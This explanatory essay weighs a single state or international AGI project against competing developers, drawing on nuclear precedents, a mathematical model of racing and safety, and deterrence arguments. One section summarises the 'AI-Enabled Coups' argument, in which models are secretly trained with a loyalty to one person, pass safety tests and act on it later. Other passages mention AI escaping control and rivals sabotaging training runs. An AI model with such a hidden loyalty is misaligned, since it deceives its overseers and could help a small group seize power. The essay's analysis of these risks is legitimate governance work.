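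*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines the idea that governments should develop AGI together. On Forethought's podcast, researcher Rose Hadshar and host Fin Moorhouse discussed an "Intelsat model", which treats AGI as commercial infrastructure. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, allocated votes according to investment, and the American member began with about 61% of the shares. Under a similar arrangement, the United States would keep the largest say, which might persuade it to take part, and its allies would get a share of the proceeds. But the coalition would still have a rival if China did not join.

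### The atomic precedents

In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that produced it. The Act also made information about atomic weapons secret by default. Private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. Congress later broke up the commission because its roles conflicted. A state AI project would have the same problem if the agency that built the models also decided whether they were safe.

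Two months before the Act, the United States had offered to give up its monopoly. Under the Baruch Plan, presented to the United Nations by the financier Bernard Baruch, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Americans would have destroyed their bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first and would not give up its veto. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

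*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likens a CERN for AI to the Baruch Plan. The United States and China would have much the same dispute about who goes first. American laboratories would have to hand over their most valuable technology before they could be sure that China had no secret project, and China would have to stop its own work while American researchers still knew more.

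Aschenbrenner prefers another precedent, the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. This precedent is less encouraging than it looks, because most members of Congress did not know about the agreement when they passed the 1946 Act, which largely cut Britain off from American atomic research. Allies joining an AI project would want a treaty that Congress had approved.

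The comparison with atomic weapons is weak in several respects. In 1946 the American government already owned the bomb programme because it had paid for it, whereas it would have to take over frontier AI from companies with investors and millions of customers, or buy a stake in them. Cost is also less of a barrier to private work than it was then. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $100 billion today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. That is roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a single private data-centre programme, when the article appeared.

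The United States also had no nuclear-armed rival until 1949, whereas China already has capable AI developers. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were easier to separate, so the state could license reactors and keep bombs for itself. A general-purpose model that gives tax advice may also be able to attack a network. A state monopoly on that model would take away a product people use every day, but without a monopoly, a model that can be used as a weapon would stay in private hands.

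### How a race lowers safety

The case for merging the laboratories assumes that competition makes developers careless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of how that could happen. It has five variables:

- **n** is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
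- **µ** measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If µ is high, cutting safety gains a team little.
- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- **e** is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

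In an example with e = 1 and µ = 1, two teams each choose a safety level without knowing their own capability or their rival's. If both have chosen 0.8, a team that cuts its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e = 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. The cut also makes a disaster 0.01 more likely if the team wins, which happens half the time, so it loses 0.005. The team therefore makes the cut, and its rival does so for the same reason. Both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then one in two, which neither team wanted.

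The general formula, for teams without information about capability, is:

risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n

With µ = 1, it gives these risks:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win. With five teams, cutting safety still raises a team's chance of winning by just as much, but the team has only a one-in-five chance of being the one whose AI goes wrong. Enmity between teams raises the risk because it makes losing worse.

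More information generally raises the risk. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk rises from one half to two thirds if they know their own capabilities, or everyone's. Adding teams generally raises the risk too, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

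The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows µ or e for the real industry. The model also assumes that every team chooses its safety level only once, and it leaves out regulators, customers who prefer safer products, and small accidents that might make everyone more careful. But it does explain why even well-meaning developers might take risks that none of them would take alone.

### What a merger would change

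Suppose the race has three teams, two American and one Chinese, with e = 1 and µ = 1. If the American teams merge, the risk falls from 67% to 50%, but it remains high because the Chinese team is still racing. In this model, only a project that included every serious competitor would end the race, so the argument supports a worldwide project more strongly than a national one.

A merger could also raise enmity. Two companies competing for customers might have e = 0.5, because each could live with the other's success. A national project whose stated aim is to overpower China might raise that figure to 1. In the table, moving from three teams at 0.5 to two teams at 1 increases the risk from 33% to 50%. Whatever the starting level, merging three teams into two lowers the risk only if enmity rises by less than half. (The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, so it can't represent two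 friendly American laboratories facing a hostile foreign one.)

Aschenbrenner would reply that a merged project could pool its chips and talent and "spend some of our lead" on safety. The model also supports this argument. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity (e). With e = 1, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the risk of disaster from 80% to 60%. But if enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1 while the lead doubled, the safety level would not change.

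Whether a merger would widen America's lead over China is uncertain. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) says that pooling computing power would speed up American work, but that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would probably slow it down. China might respond by centralising its own developers or trying harder to steal the models. A government that had justified the project as a race might also find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

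Another argument for having fewer projects, which does not depend on racing, is that each project is another chance for someone to build an AI that escapes control. If five projects each carry an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. Merging four of them would leave two projects and reduce that chance to just under 10%, if each still carried a 5% risk. This benefit would disappear if the merger made both remaining projects less careful and raised the risk of each to 12%.

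Competition can also improve safety. Companies have a reason to look for faults in one another's systems, and researchers at Amazon found the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June suspension. Forethought expects a merged project to lose some of this scrutiny, while teams inside it might still compete for computing power and promotion.

The security argument for a single project is less clear than its supporters suggest. One project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government expertise, but it would also be a more attractive target. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. The government could instead secure several companies or make them meet its standards. Forethought isn't sure whether a merger would make theft less likely.

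### How a rival might respond

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main assumptions behind the race but argue that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and other states know it, then those states have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Poor secrecy would let China keep pace by stealing the research, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, while secrecy good enough to keep spies out might lead China to attack.

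A country that finished first would still have to control a system able to defeat every army, including its own, and it would have built that system in a hurry. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But a sudden jump leaves the least time to develop ways to control the system.

The paper therefore describes the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state scores 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone, and 0 if it holds back alone. Each state then does best by matching what the other does. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine. Inspections would only need to give each state that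 much confidence.

But this depends on leaders putting a low value on winning alone. If they scored it at 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the other side did. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how easily this could happen. An American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally disastrous, so it builds. It would change its mind only if an agreement brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

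Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about achieving that, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. This part of their argument is less convincing, because satellite images can show the buildings but not whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train the next model. They acknowledge that training spread over many sites, or cheaper methods, would make control harder.

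Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors are a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company. They rely more on threats than on trust, and call the present situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that seeks sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals might start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack power or cooling systems, and bomb the data centre as a late resort.

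*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an American Manhattan Project as a compound in the desert, visible to satellites and open to attack, where many of the top researchers would be Chinese nationals. The commission did not propose such a compound, and its contracts could leave the work spread among existing companies. Moving data centres underground would help little, because construction could take three to five times as long, giving rivals more time for sabotage.

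Private laboratories also face the threat of sabotage, so it isn't a decisive objection to a state project. But an official programme "dedicated to racing" would give China a clearer reason to act and perhaps a single site to attack. Deterrence also needs both sides to be able to recognise a forbidden project. A missile launch during the Cold War was hard to mistake for anything else, but a large training run could be the start of a bid for dominance or an update to a chatbot. A mistaken attack could start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from, more likely to end in war.

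### How one project could help someone seize power

The objection that weighs most with Forethought concerns the project's own leaders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who wants to seize a country by force needs many people's help, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building.
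2. Advanced AI could do the work of soldiers, officials, analysts and hackers. A leader would then need far fewer willing people.
3. The head of a government or army could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
4. The head of an AI project could secretly train loyalty into its models. They would pass safety tests and act on that loyalty later, after the army or government had come to rely on them.
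5. A few insiders could also keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons better than anyone trying to stop them.
6. By any of these routes, a small group could take power even in an established democracy, and AI enforcement might then make it very hard to remove.

A single state project makes most of these steps easier. With several developers, experts at one company might detect a hidden loyalty in another's model, and a group that kept its best system secret would soon face competitors with similar systems. A single project has no such competitors, and it would work so closely with the government that the two could hardly check each other.

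Aschenbrenner thinks private control is more dangerous, because a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept a very powerful military in check for generations. This is a serious argument, and competition between companies would not by itself prevent a hidden loyalty in one of their models. But step 2 removes the officers who can refuse. The old checks would survive only if the AI systems also refused illegal orders and someone outside the project could verify that they would.

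Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to write rules against using models to seize power, train the models to follow those rules, and have auditors check the models for secret loyalties. They say the strongest systems should be available to several parties, including those responsible for oversight, so that no small group has sole access. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

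A merged project could adopt most of these safeguards but would struggle with the last, because there is no independent supplier of comparable models if the only frontier developer belongs to the state. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of what would be lost, since Anthropic could refuse a contract term and also brought the disagreement into public view. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's main officials. Confirmation would help at the start, but it would not keep senators informed about what the models were doing a year later.

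Forethought considers similar protections, such as limits on the project's right to lobby or buy advertising, and licences for companies to sell access to its models. It doubts that they would last. Rival companies have to sell good products to survive, but a monopoly would offer them only because a policy required it, and its leaders could change the policy. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project is "probably net bad", mainly for this reason, though it calls the whole question very uncertain. It would reconsider if the government could protect one project from theft but not several, or if regulation could not stop American companies from racing.

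### State involvement without a merger

The government could leave several developers in place and still get much of what it wants from a single project. It could protect each company's models from foreign spies, pay for specific military systems under contract, and put its own evaluators inside the laboratories. It could also require a central body's approval before anyone trained a significantly more capable model, which would slow all the American developers together and remove much of the reason to cut corners. Requiring approval would mean licensing development, a stronger power than the temporary orders in the FRONTIER Act.

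Forethought suggests a further rule to stop one company from getting too far ahead. The leader would have to sell its competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one, a measure that also counts gains from better algorithms. The rule would limit the leader's power, but each sale would put a strong model on more servers, where a spy might steal it. Cheap access through the leader's own servers would be safer, but the leader could then cut a competitor off.

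A compromise would centralise only the most dangerous stage. A public project would do the main training and safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The companies would still compete over products, but the project alone would control the newest model, so most of the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe would remain.

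Rising training costs alone don't require a single developer, though supporters of a full merger sometimes cite them to argue that it is inevitable. If sales of AGI bring in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the market and both make money. National security concerns will probably lead the government to get more involved, but it can do so through contracts and partnerships. Partial involvement does require officials to regulate well, which is hard in a field that changes every few months. But a government too weak to do that would probably also struggle to run a safe monopoly.

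In 2026 American policy moved towards partial state involvement. The Trump administration reviewed models before release, suspended two of them and discussed taking small stakes in their developers, but it does not appear to have proposed merging the laboratories. The president compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025, but it uses government laboratories and data for scientific research and leaves the frontier companies separate. Amodei's November plan would regulate competing companies rather than combine them. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it could still prove correct.

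Some research published in 2026 questions whether states need to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* instead includes a draft treaty for building AGI jointly, though its author does not plan to develop the idea further. Either course would require rival governments to give up an advantage before they trust one another, which is the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan.
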